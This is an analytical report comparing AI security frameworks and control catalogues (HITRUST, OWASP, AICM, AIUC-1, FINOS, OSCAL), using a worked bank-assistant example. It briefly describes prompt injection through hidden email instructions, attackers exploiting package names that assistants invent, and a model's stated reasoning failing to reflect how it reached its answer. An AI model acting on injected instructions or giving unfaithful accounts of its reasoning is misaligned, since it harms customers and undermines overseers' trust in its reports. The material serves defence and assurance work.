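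A certifier such as HITRUST needs requirements that different assessors will judge in the same way, and a scope that customers can understand. HITRUST's *AI security threats* explains that it compared 22 documents, then left out threats that did not relate to the security of deployed systems or that concerned users of AI in general. HITRUST kept confabulation, perhaps partly because of OWASP's list. That list was one of the four sources HITRUST had built into its catalogue by then, and it already had an entry on overreliance, the habit of trusting a model's output without checking it.

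OWASP recommends training users to check a model's output, but HITRUST's AI security requirements cover only the people who build and deploy the system, so its certificate doesn't cover this training. HITRUST planned to add requirements for users in version 12 of its catalogue, due in the second half of 2025, but the catalogue was still at version 11.9 in October 2026.

OWASP had a further reason to keep misinformation, which ranked far higher in the incident record than in the practitioners' vote. Invicti describes this gap as the widest on the list.

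### The case for a narrow scope

The preface to AISVS explains the standard's scope in terms of testing. OWASP excludes controls that serve only operational or business objectives and guidance that an auditor cannot verify objectively. A short list of precise requirements is easier to audit than a long one that mixes login rules with fairness and reputation.

But testability does not fully explain which matters the sets leave out, because bias can be measured too. The bank could ask its assistant 400 questions in standard English and another 400 of equal difficulty in non-standard English. If the assistant answered 95% of the standard-English questions correctly and 88% of the others, the seven-point gap would be more than three times its standard error of about two points. The hard part is deciding how large a gap is acceptable, which is a question of law and policy.

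The argument about ownership is stronger. HITRUST's *Not inclusive of risks introduced by simply using AI* describes ethics, privacy and safety as fields on a par with cybersecurity. A security team knows how to protect credentials, but it lacks the training and authority to decide which differences in lending are lawful. If a catalogue gave it that job, the compliance department might assume someone else was handling the problem.

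This only works if another team takes responsibility, and outside assurance is weaker for that team's work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, HITRUST's wider assessment of AI risk management has 51 controls but does not lead to a certificate. A supplier that wants something to show its customers therefore has more reason to pay for the security assessment.

### The case for a wide scope

OWASP uses two scenarios to argue for a wider scope. In the first, attackers find software package names that coding assistants often invent, then publish malicious packages under those names. Developers who follow the assistants' suggestions install the attackers' code. In the second, a company's medical chatbot gives poor information that harms patients, and the company loses a lawsuit even though no attacker was involved.

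The first scenario shows that a security team cannot safely ignore false output, because an attacker can exploit an unintentional error. The second shows only that false output is harmful, which both sides accept. A supporter of a narrow scope could reply that the company needed better clinical testing, and that calling the failure a security problem would not have provided it.

Agents make the distinction harder to maintain. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, says that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when a model's output drives a decision or a tool call. If the bank's assistant mistakes a legitimate payment for fraud, it may open an unwanted dispute. A hidden instruction in an email could have the same result. Limiting the assistant's permissions and requiring a person's approval would reduce the damage in both cases, so the bank needs these controls whichever team owns them.

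Other defences depend on whether the false output is accidental or caused by an attacker. An attacker, unlike an accidental error, may adapt when the bank adds a filter. Checking output against the fee schedule corrects accidental errors, but if an attacker has altered the schedule, the check will confirm the false fee. The incident record doesn't settle whether false output counts as a security problem either, because it shows how often false output causes trouble, not whether security controls would have prevented it.

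Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "integrity". US federal law defines it for information security as guarding against the improper modification or destruction of information. An invented fee in a chat reply changes no stored record, so it would not normally count as an integrity failure. HITRUST uses the word more broadly to include the accuracy of a model's output, so by that definition false output belongs in a security catalogue even when no attacker is involved.

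### Two certified banks

Suppose two banks hold HITRUST's AI certificate alongside an e1, and both let their assistants answer customers directly. At the first bank, software checks every deadline and fee in a reply against the approved documents and passes the question to an employee if any of them don't match. At the second, employees can reject a proposed dispute, but nothing checks the replies.

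A customer of each bank asks how long they have to dispute a payment. The limit is 60 days, but both assistants produce 90. The first bank's software catches the error. The second bank's customer waits until day 75 and loses the right to dispute the payment.

The second bank could have obtained its certificate in two ways. HITRUST requires that an application's "human operators" be able to evaluate output before relying on it. An assessor might interpret "human operators" as the employees who handle disputes and find that the bank complies. A stricter assessor might give the bank zero for this requirement, but high scores on other requirements could still bring its average above the minimum.

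A company choosing between the two would need to see the score for 12.09abAISecSystem.3 and ask what checks a reply before a customer reads it. An AIUC-1 certificate might also help, since its outside tests cover invented facts and should show how often an assistant produces them.

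## How far can published mappings and coverage figures be relied on?

Published mappings are useful for finding related controls, but they are weak evidence that an organisation that meets one document also meets another. They can also go out of date, because an entry that was correct can point to the wrong risk after a new edition of a risk list. Coverage figures need even more care. For example, one published mapping of AIUC-1 gives 28%, 47% or 58% coverage, depending on what the reader counts.

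### What the AICM's gap figures measure

For version 1.1 of the AICM, the Cloud Security Alliance compared all 247 control objectives with five other documents. "No gap" means that the other document covers the AICM control, "partial gap" that it covers some of it, and "full gap" that it covers none of it. Bregkou reports these totals:

| Document | Alignment rating | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
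|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | Highest | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, Q2 2026 | High | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST's AI RMF and generative AI profile | Lower | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

The figures measure how much of the AICM each document covers, not the reverse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, a draft of one of the five comparisons, says it is meant to help organisations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the AICM.

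Coverage can be very different in each direction. If one list has 10 controls and another has the same 10 plus 90 more, the longer list covers all of the shorter one, but the shorter list covers only 10% of the longer one. Bregkou nevertheless uses the ISO/IEC 42001 figures to support calling the AICM an "implementation bridge" for organisations that want the ISO certificate. The AICM may well help them, but the 59% figure is not evidence that it does. To show that, a mapper would have to start from each ISO requirement and look for AICM controls that meet it.

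The ranking also depends on how the reader treats partial gaps. AIUC-1 has no gap on 70 controls, compared with 50 for the EU AI Act. If partial coverage counts too, the Act is ahead, with 162 controls (66%) to AIUC-1's 143 (58%). A partial gap could be one missing detail or most of the control, and the totals do not distinguish between them.

C5, the general cloud catalogue that AIC4 providers also have to meet, probably accounts for much of AIC4's 85% score. Most of the AICM's domains also come from a cloud catalogue, and Bregkou treats an AIC4 or C5 certificate as equally good preparation for the AICM. If the 85% includes C5, it is not comparable with AIUC-1's 28%, which excludes the general standards that AIUC-1 relies on.

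The ratings reflect a judgement about scope as well as the counts. Bregkou rates AIUC-1 "High" because most of its gaps are deliberate. NIST's AI documents also leave infrastructure security to a companion, SP 800-53, but they get the lowest rating. Their 18 full matches may justify that rating, but Bregkou doesn't say how many of their 110 full gaps are deliberate, so readers cannot adjust the NIST score in the same way.

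Even a "no gap" rating can overstate coverage. This is easier to see in OWASP's AI Exchange, which explains its ratings in words. In 2024, OWASP's *Threats through use* rated two ISO 27002 controls, on logging and monitoring, as fully covering its own control on monitoring the use of a model, but added that the ISO text has no details on patterns of AI attacks. It also rated an ISO/IEC 42001 entry as full coverage, "but on a high abstraction level". A bank could satisfy such an entry with logs that nobody searches for prompt injection. A table of totals would probably count both ratings as "no gap" and omit the reservations.

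### AIUC-1 without the subjects it leaves to others

Of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps, 97 concern general security subjects that it leaves to other standards, and the other seven are specific to AI. Removing the 97 leaves a base of 150 controls.

| Base | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 247 controls | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| Without the 97 | 70 (47%) | 73 (49%) | 7 (5%) |

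If a supplier has only an AIUC-1 certificate, the bank should use the first row. If the supplier also has an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report for the same systems, the second row is a fairer measure of what AIUC-1 contributes. The bank still has to look for the 97 controls in those other documents, because the other standards may not cover the subjects AIUC-1 leaves to them.

The adjustment also favours AIUC-1, because it removes only controls that AIUC-1 does not cover. Some of the 73 partial gaps and 70 full matches may also concern general security. A more careful method would first sort all 247 controls by whether they fall within AIUC-1's scope, then count the matches.

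#### Do the seven gaps hold up?

Bregkou names five of the seven. These five can be compared with *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a restatement of AIUC-1 as 49 short controls by LatticeFlow AI, an AI assessment company. It uses version 2026-01 of AIUC-1, which is older than the version in Bregkou's figures, so the results below are provisional.

| AICM control that AIUC-1 lacks | Closest AIUC-1 controls | Does the gap hold? |
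|---|---|---|
| AIS-15, telling instructions from data | B001, B002 and B005, on testing for, detecting and blocking malicious input | Only in a narrow sense |
| MDS-13, safe file formats for models | B008, protecting the environment where the model runs | Yes |
| DSP-24, relevance and differentiation of training data | A001, a policy on using customers' data for training | Yes |
| SEF-04, testing the response to AI incidents | E001 to E003, plans for breaches, harmful output and hallucinations | Yes, because nobody has to rehearse the plans |
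| STA-09, a bill of materials for the service | E006, checks on model suppliers | Yes, because the checks need not produce a list of components |

AIUC-1 requires outside specialists to test for prompt injection (B001), real-time detection (B002), and a filter that blocks malicious input before the model processes it (B005). Bregkou describes the AIS-15 gap as "prompt-injection as a positive control", which a reader could wrongly take to mean that AIUC-1 ignores prompt injection.

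AIS-15 is narrower than Bregkou's description suggests. Its text, given in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), calls for mechanisms that help the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and system instructions. Auditors look for techniques such as special markers around the user's text. The AICM covers filtering in another control, AIS-09, which closely resembles B005.

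AIUC-1 therefore lacks one technique against prompt injection, and that technique is not fully reliable. A bank choosing an agent would learn more from the results of the B001 tests than from proof that the supplier uses markers.

### How OWASP's Crosswalk is made

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is much broader than the AICM's mappings. According to OWASP, the 1 September version links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST, ISO and MITRE.

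Emmanuel Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, the project's own guide, describes how the project worked in April 2026, when it covered 41 vulnerabilities from three lists. Contributors used a common template to write one file for each pairing of a risk list with an outside framework, 67 in all. Each file recorded which of the framework's controls address which vulnerabilities on the list. Scripts then turned the files into structured data and generated a report for each framework.

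Another script checks each file's sections, links and counts, but not whether a control reduces the risk. The project has rules on maintainers' roles, how quickly they should respond to proposed changes, and how they make decisions. The guide does not mention having two people map the same item independently, which Hamer and colleagues did when they updated their mapping of attacks to security tasks.

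The project's question covers only one relationship, "address". The reports include notes on individual controls, but the guide describes no standard way to record whether a control prevents or detects an attack, or how much risk remains. The Crosswalk is therefore a crosswalk in the strict sense, and the bank would have to judge for itself how much each control helps.

#### The coverage score

The project's web tool also produces a coverage score. The user selects the frameworks the organisation implements, and the tool shows which risks they leave uncovered. This takes about a minute, but the tool treats each framework as fully implemented everywhere. If the bank's ISO 27001 certificate covers its payments system but not the new assistant, the bank might still select ISO 27001, and the tool would treat the standard as implemented for both.

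Users can upload test results to raise the score's label from "Self-Assessed" to "Partially Validated" or "Tool-Validated". In April, the highest label required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so a "Tool-Validated" score could include 21 risks that nobody had tested. Compliance reports also counted as evidence. The project's own script generates such reports from the mappings, so they don't show that a safeguard works.

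Some of the project's other percentages also need interpretation. The guide puts data operations at 52% of the "threat surface" in OWASP's data security list. This probably means that 11 of the list's 21 entries concern data operations. If so, the figure doesn't measure how many attacks involve data operations or how much harm those attacks do.

### Two mappings of AIUC-1 that disagree

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), released on 25 May, also maps the AIUC-1 requirements to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate can look up which agent risks its controls address, and a team that starts from a risk can find the related requirements. Being able to search in both directions does not mean that the two documents cover each other equally.

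The mapping identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, schema controls, and supply chain attestation (evidence of where a system's components came from).

Seven weeks later, Bregkou listed identity among the areas that AIUC-1 covers strongly. Both judgements may be right, because "identity" can mean different things. As LatticeFlow AI restates it, B007 requires access controls for users and administrators, which would match ordinary identity controls in the AICM. The agentic list deals more with the agent's own credentials and the permissions others delegate to it. AIUC-1 limits an agent's actions in B006 and its tool calls in D003, but none of the 49 restated controls covers how an agent proves its identity or when its credentials change.

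A bank buying an agent could use an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence about who can administer the agent. The bank would have to ask separately about the agent's credentials, perhaps using AISVS requirement C9.4.3.

The difference over containment is harder to resolve. The AICM's control AIS-13 requires AI tools and plugins to run in isolated environments. Bregkou reports strong coverage of application security, the domain that contains AIS-13, and does not name AIS-13 among the AI-specific full gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance may have judged that AIUC-1 covers isolation at least partly, or AIS-13 may be one of the two gaps that Bregkou leaves unnamed. A partial gap would be consistent with OWASP's call for expanded requirements. The domain summary and the totals fit either explanation, so a reader would need to check the AIS-13 row in the mapping itself.

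The mappings are more consistent on suppliers. Bregkou names the missing bill of materials, and OWASP names supply chain attestation. These are different documents, but a supplier would need to know what its service contains to produce either.

### How mappings go out of date

Every number in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications except LLM01 and LLM02 refers to a different risk in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 edition. CoSAI's control records use the 2025 numbers without giving the year, so anyone who looks them up in the current list will often find the wrong risk.

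| CoSAI control | Tag | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 | Correct 2026 number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Execution Bounds | LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling | LLM06 |
| Agent Permissions | LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption | LLM03 |
| Output Validation and Sanitization | LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM10 |
| Inter-Component Transport Security | LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency | LLM04 |

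The LLM10 tag on Agent Execution Bounds now points to a risk about unchecked output, which a limit on tool calls does little to reduce. A broken-link checker won't detect the mismatch, because LLM10 still exists.

Converting the numbers can also introduce errors. Suppose an analyst correctly changes the tag on Agent Execution Bounds from LLM10 to LLM06 but doesn't add the year. A colleague who assumes all the tags are from 2025 may convert it again, to LLM03, and the control will then appear to address Excessive Agency. Writing the tag as "LLM06:2026" prevents the second conversion.

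A mapping may be unreliable even when it cites the correct risk number, because a risk's scope can change. For example, a control that protects only the system prompt matched System Prompt Leakage in 2025, but it covers only part of Hidden Context Exposure, the broader entry that replaced it.

#### Which editions do the catalogues cite?

FINOS adds the year to its tags in version 3, so readers can interpret its mixture of 2025 and 2026 numbers. Its reference list from July 2026, before that version, gave the edition of the agentic list but not of the LLM list.

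The introduction to Databricks' compendium, the spreadsheet that accompanies DASF, mentions the OWASP lists for language models and machine learning without giving their editions, and warns that the material may contain "inaccuracies or omissions". A team using the spreadsheet should check each OWASP tag against the risk Databricks describes, and not assume that an update to DASF also updated the tags.

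RAND prints each risk's name beside its number, so readers can identify the risk even when the number is out of date. For example, its security controls cite "LLM04: Model Denial of Service", from an edition before 2025. LLM04 became Data and Model Poisoning in 2025 and Supply Chain in 2026.

OWASP's Crosswalk has a script that checks its sources every week and opens a task when it finds a change. This should shorten the delay in updating the mappings, although a person still has to revise them. In April, the Crosswalk used the 2025 LLM list. OWASP announced the September version less than a month after the new list came out, but the announcement does not name the edition used, so readers should check the files before using their numbers.

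AIUC-1 also changes quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft mapping used version 1.0 of the AICM and was open for comment until 28 December 2025. The July 2026 figures compare AICM 1.1 with AIUC-1's Q2 2026 version. A supplier certified against a later version may have closed some of these gaps or opened new ones.

### What to check before relying on a mapping

Suppose a supplier tells the bank that its AIUC-1 certificate has "High" alignment with the AICM. Before accepting this as evidence, the bank should:

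1. **Rewrite the claim with its direction and base.** "AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the AICM's 247 controls" is much clearer than "High". If the supplier prefers 47%, it should provide evidence for the 97 controls that this figure leaves out.
2. **Compare the editions.** The certificate, the mapping and the bank's own list of requirements should all use the same versions. For OWASP's lists, the bank should match the risk's name as well as its number.
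3. **Read both texts for the controls that matter most.** For an agent that can open disputes, these include agent boundaries (AIS-11) and isolation (AIS-13). The bank should look for differences in who must act, how often, and under what conditions.
4. **Look for a second mapping.** If two mappings disagree, the bank should find out whether they use the same words for different things before deciding that one is wrong.
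5. **Test a random sample of the remaining matches.** If the bank checks 20 of the 70 "no gap" entries and all 20 are right, it can be 95% confident that no more than 8 of the 70 are wrong. If it finds several errors in the sample, it should use the mapping only to find related controls and judge each match itself.

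## How can an organisation meet several catalogues without repeating the work?

An organisation can meet several catalogues by working from one merged list of controls. It should merge two entries only if they match exactly or one contains everything in the other. Entries that stay separate can still share evidence. In the bank example below, 12 entries from three catalogues become 10 controls, and the evidence falls from 29 items to 22.

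### The procedure

1. List the AI systems, with the model each one uses, the data it reads and the actions it can take.
2. Name an owner for each part of each system. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to define where the provider's responsibility for implementing and validating controls ends and their own begins.
3. Choose one catalogue as the base, and select the entries that apply to the systems.
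4. Add what the organisation's sector and platform require. A bank that uses the FS AI RMF, for example, would add the objectives for its adoption stage.
5. Compare each added entry with the list. Merge two entries only if they are equal or one is a subset of the other, and keep the wider text.
6. Keep all other entries separate, even if they overlap.
7. Attach evidence to each control, with its date and the version of the system it covers.
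8. Set a review date for every mapping, and record which editions it compares.

Keeping the wider text matters in step 5. The cloud control in FINOS's *Model Version Pinning* tests only whether an application names a model version. The broader mitigation, AIR-PREV-010 (also numbered MI-10), requires the bank to check new versions for bias and security flaws and to regularly audit live systems to confirm they still use the approved version. The bank would lose those requirements if it kept only the cloud control.

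For step 8, a year is a reasonable maximum between reviews. The bank should review a mapping sooner if either document has a new edition, since the numbering may change, or if the system gains a new tool or model.

### Which catalogue should be the base?

A sector catalogue suits an organisation whose main concern is its supervisor. The FS AI RMF comes with more than 400 pages of example evidence, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a US law firm. The firm expects bank examiners to ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. If it is right, a bank that organises its records around those questions would have less to rearrange before an examination. The bank would also need a general security catalogue, which sector catalogues for AI don't replace.

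A vendor's catalogue is the quickest to apply because it refers to settings that engineers can turn on. It makes sense for a small company that runs everything on one platform. But if the company changes platform, it has to replace the base catalogue and redo every mapping to it.

A vendor-neutral catalogue such as the AICM avoids that problem, but the bank has to take precise tests from elsewhere.

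Some large organisations already have their own catalogue. *Compliance Automated Standard Solution (COMPASS), Part 10* (Agarwal, DeGenaro and Sailer, 2026) describes how IBM maps outside frameworks to its internal IT Security Standard. IBM then needs only one new mapping for each new regulation, and can leave its records of how individual systems work unchanged. An organisation with a well-maintained catalogue should probably keep it as the base, because replacing it would mean reattaching all the evidence.

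### The bank assistant's merged list

Suppose the bank has no such catalogue and may change its cloud platform, so it chooses the AICM as its base. It adds two FINOS catalogues, the AI framework for the sector and the *CCC Generative AI Platform Controls* (CCC stands for Common Cloud Controls) for the cloud platform. This third catalogue has eight controls for generative AI and imports ten general ones, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. It is a development version, so the bank should keep a dated copy of the text it used.

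The example uses four entries from each catalogue. A complete list would be much longer. An asterisk marks evidence that serves two controls.

| Control on the merged list | Entries it covers | Owner | Evidence | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment every year | AICM A&A-02 | Internal audit | Assessor's report on the assistant; model provider's own report | 2 |
| Correction of audit findings | AICM A&A-06 | Security team | Action plan with deadlines; results of retests | 2 |
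| Security boundaries for agents | AICM AIS-11 | Software team | Table of permitted tools\*; test of a forbidden request\* | 2 |
| Logging and monitoring of inputs | AICM LOG-15 | Security team | Sample of the log; record of an alert and the response | 2 |
| Model version pinning | FINOS MI-10, CCC.GenAI.CN07 | Software team | Approval record; comparison of old and new versions; rollback rehearsal; contract clause on notice; sample of calls that name the version | 5 |
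| AI firewall | FINOS MI-17, CCC.GenAI.CN01 | Software team | Filter policy\*; tests with malicious input; tests for leaked data in replies\* | 3 |
| Least privilege for the agent | FINOS MI-18 | Software team | Table of permitted tools\*; test of a forbidden request\*; record of the latest privilege review | 3 |
| Human approval of large disputes | FINOS MI-24 | Payments department | Test in which a person rejects a dispute; log of approvals | 2 |
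| Output filtering | CCC.GenAI.CN02 | Software team | Filter policy\*; tests for leaked data in replies\*; tests for wrong fees and deadlines | 3 |
| Least privilege for tools | CCC.GenAI.CN06 | Payments department | List of the dispute function's permissions; test of a forbidden action with the function's account | 2 |

Before merging, the bank has 12 entries that need 29 items of evidence. The two merges remove two entries and three duplicate items, leaving 10 controls and 26 items. Four of those items each serve two controls, so the bank has to produce only 22. This is a starting set, since MI-10 alone could justify several more.

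CN01 covers sensitive data in prompts as well as attacks, so it is a subset of MI-17 only if the bank's filter policy covers both. Merging the two controls depends on this assumption, which the bank should record beside the mapping.

CN02 and MI-17 both cover the model's output, but they stay separate because CN02 includes "unreliable" output, such as a wrong dispute deadline, while MI-17 mainly covers leaks and harmful or forbidden content. AIS-11 and MI-18 also stay separate because least privilege is only one kind of boundary, and the bank might need others, such as an isolated environment for running code.

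#### A tempting merge that leaves a requirement unmet

MI-18 and CN06 both call for least privilege, but MI-18 mainly limits what an agent can reach, while CN06 limits the permissions of the tools it calls. The bank therefore has reason to keep them separate, even though merging them would save two items of evidence.

Suppose the assistant can call only the dispute function, but the function's account on the payments system can also issue refunds. An attacker who exploited a bug in the function could issue refunds too. The bank's evidence for MI-18 would not show the problem, because the table of permitted tools would correctly list only the dispute function and the software would block the assistant's request for any other tool.

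FINOS has a similar rule in MI-18, under which each program that an agent starts on a computer should have only the privileges it needs. This rule overlaps with CN06 but does not clearly cover a function's account on another system. If CN06 is kept separate, the payments department has to check that account.

### What can software check?

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a NIST-led set of data formats for catalogues, baselines, security plans and assessment results. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language OSCAL* explains that each record links back to its original control, so software can trace the effects of a change. If a catalogue's publisher revised a control on logging, for example, the bank could quickly find every system that relied on it.

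OSCAL gained a format for mappings in March 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A mapping file can record how two controls are related, the rationale for the comparison and how confident the mapper is. Software could use these fields to suggest which controls to merge, but it would have to take the rationale into account.

NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* shows why with two controls on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The first is "Implement TLS" and the second is "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". Compared by wording, the first is a subset of the second, which adds a condition. Compared by results, it is a superset, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the second.

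A system that runs TLS 1.0 meets the first control and fails the second. Agarwal and colleagues use "superset" to mean that an existing control fully satisfies a new requirement. Software that applied that rule to the comparison of results would wrongly pass the system. In step 5, the bank should therefore compare what the controls require, not how many ways there are to satisfy them.

A mapping file can also give coverage as a number from 0 to 1. By default, this number is an "arbitrary" estimate with no strict formula, according to NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index*. A value of 0.65 in an OSCAL file may therefore be no more rigorous than the same figure in a spreadsheet.

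The Cloud Security Alliance does not publish the AICM's mappings in OSCAL, so the bank would also have to convert them. This would take some judgement, because a "partial gap" could mean either "superset" or "intersects".

#### Governance as code

Governance as code means writing rules in a form that software can check while engineers build and run a system. FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes open-source projects for doing this. The bank would choose its mitigations from FINOS's AI framework and describe the assistant's design in a machine-readable file. Software would then check the controls on every build and block any release that failed. Once the assistant was live, other software would route decisions to people for approval and record each step.

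The CCC catalogues supply some of the tests. FINOS's *Automated Governance is Within Reach* suggests turning their requirements into scans, code analysis or checks of a system's behaviour. CN07 is well suited to this. Software could also check that the dispute function has no permission to issue refunds, but it could not easily determine whether an employee had thought about a dispute before approving it.

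FINOS's *From AI Principles to Executable Governance* (2026) demonstrates the approach with loan applications, in what FINOS calls a proof of concept. Agents extract data and check for fraud, compliance and credit risk. The workflow sends an application to a person if an agent gives it a high risk score or has low confidence in its output, and approves low-risk applications automatically. If an agent mistakenly gave a risky application a low score, nobody would review it, and the record would still show that the workflow had followed its rules. A bank would therefore need to test the scores separately.

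*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, FINOS's response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, recommends recording an agent's decisions and actions instead of its chain of thought, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In the bank's automated records, the dispute request and the result of the permission check are therefore better evidence than the assistant's explanation.

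FINOS links its cloud controls to Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of rules for detecting attacks on agents. FINOS's *Generative AI Platform* calls this mapping "one-way and lossy", because the rules detect attacks related to a control without necessarily meeting it.

### What does each kind of assurance establish?

The bank can use self-assessment, an outside audit and technical testing for the same control. The table applies them to CN06 and the dispute function.

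| Kind | What happens | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The payments department states that the function cannot issue refunds and names its evidence | What the bank believes, and where it has no evidence | The department's own mistakes |
| Third-party audit | An outside assessor examines the permissions and the record of changes to them | That somebody independent checked the evidence for a stated scope and period | Systems outside the scope, and later changes |
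| Technical test | A tester uses the function's account to attempt a refund in a test system | Whether the safeguard works under the tested conditions | Attacks the tester did not try, and past lapses |

Self-assessment is a sensible first step because it costs little and shows which controls lack evidence, but it cannot satisfy A&A-02, which requires an independent assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends an assessment after significant changes. It suggests follow-up tests for corrected faults, which may include simulated attacks, because an updated action plan does not show that the correction works.

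Some schemes combine these kinds of assurance. STAR for AI Level 2 adds an outside audit to a questionnaire, and AIUC-1 includes outside testing. In August 2026, FINOS offered no certificate for its AI framework and was only starting to explore a conformance programme. A buyer should therefore treat a supplier's claim to follow the framework as a self-assessment unless the supplier can show who else checked it.

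### How much duplicated work is there?

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, an average of 64 per document. These figures indicate how much an organisation might have to compare, but not how many of the mitigations are duplicates.

The most detailed figures on savings are for IBM, which manages compliance with more than 40 frameworks. Agarwal and colleagues report that IBM's existing controls fully satisfied 65% of the requirements in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on financial firms' IT. Another 25% needed some extra work, and 10% were new. They also report that IBM cut duplicate documentation by 70% and the average time to comply with a framework from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

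These figures come from an article that promotes OSCAL and does not explain how IBM measured them. Some of the saving may have come from other changes, such as better record-keeping. The law is not specific to generative AI, so the bank should not expect a 65% match between AI catalogues. In the bank's example, merging removed 2 of the 12 entries (17%), and merging and sharing together removed 7 of the 29 evidence items (24%). Those percentages depend on which entries the example includes.

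FINOS told the Financial Stability Board that firms duplicate costs when each writes its own controls, but gave no figure. Carter and Ellison (2026), in *AI and Open Source in Financial Services*, report that financial firms gain no competitive advantage from developing separate AI compliance frameworks. Their report draws on a summit that FINOS hosted for about 50 people. FINOS promotes shared frameworks, so neither source is independent evidence that sharing them saves money.

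Uptake of OSCAL has been slow. NIST says automation can reduce audits from months to minutes, but FedRAMP (2026) reports that in 2025 it processed more than 100 approvals under the fifth revision of SP 800-53 without receiving any submissions in OSCAL. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates the first submissions to 2022 and says that FedRAMP's office shut down its OSCAL work in 2025.

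US government policy may increase demand for machine-readable formats such as OSCAL. A White House memorandum, as reproduced by FedRAMP, gave agencies until 25 July 2026 to get their compliance tools to read and produce OSCAL or a successor. MeriTalk reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the first agency to submit a security plan in OSCAL. Cloud providers asked for more time to replace their manual documents, and FedRAMP now plans to phase in machine-readable packages over two years.

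The bank can keep its mappings in a spreadsheet without waiting for its suppliers to adopt OSCAL. The spreadsheet could have columns for the full identifiers, editions, relationship, rationale, owner and review date. The bank can convert the mappings later if an auditor or customer wants them in OSCAL format.
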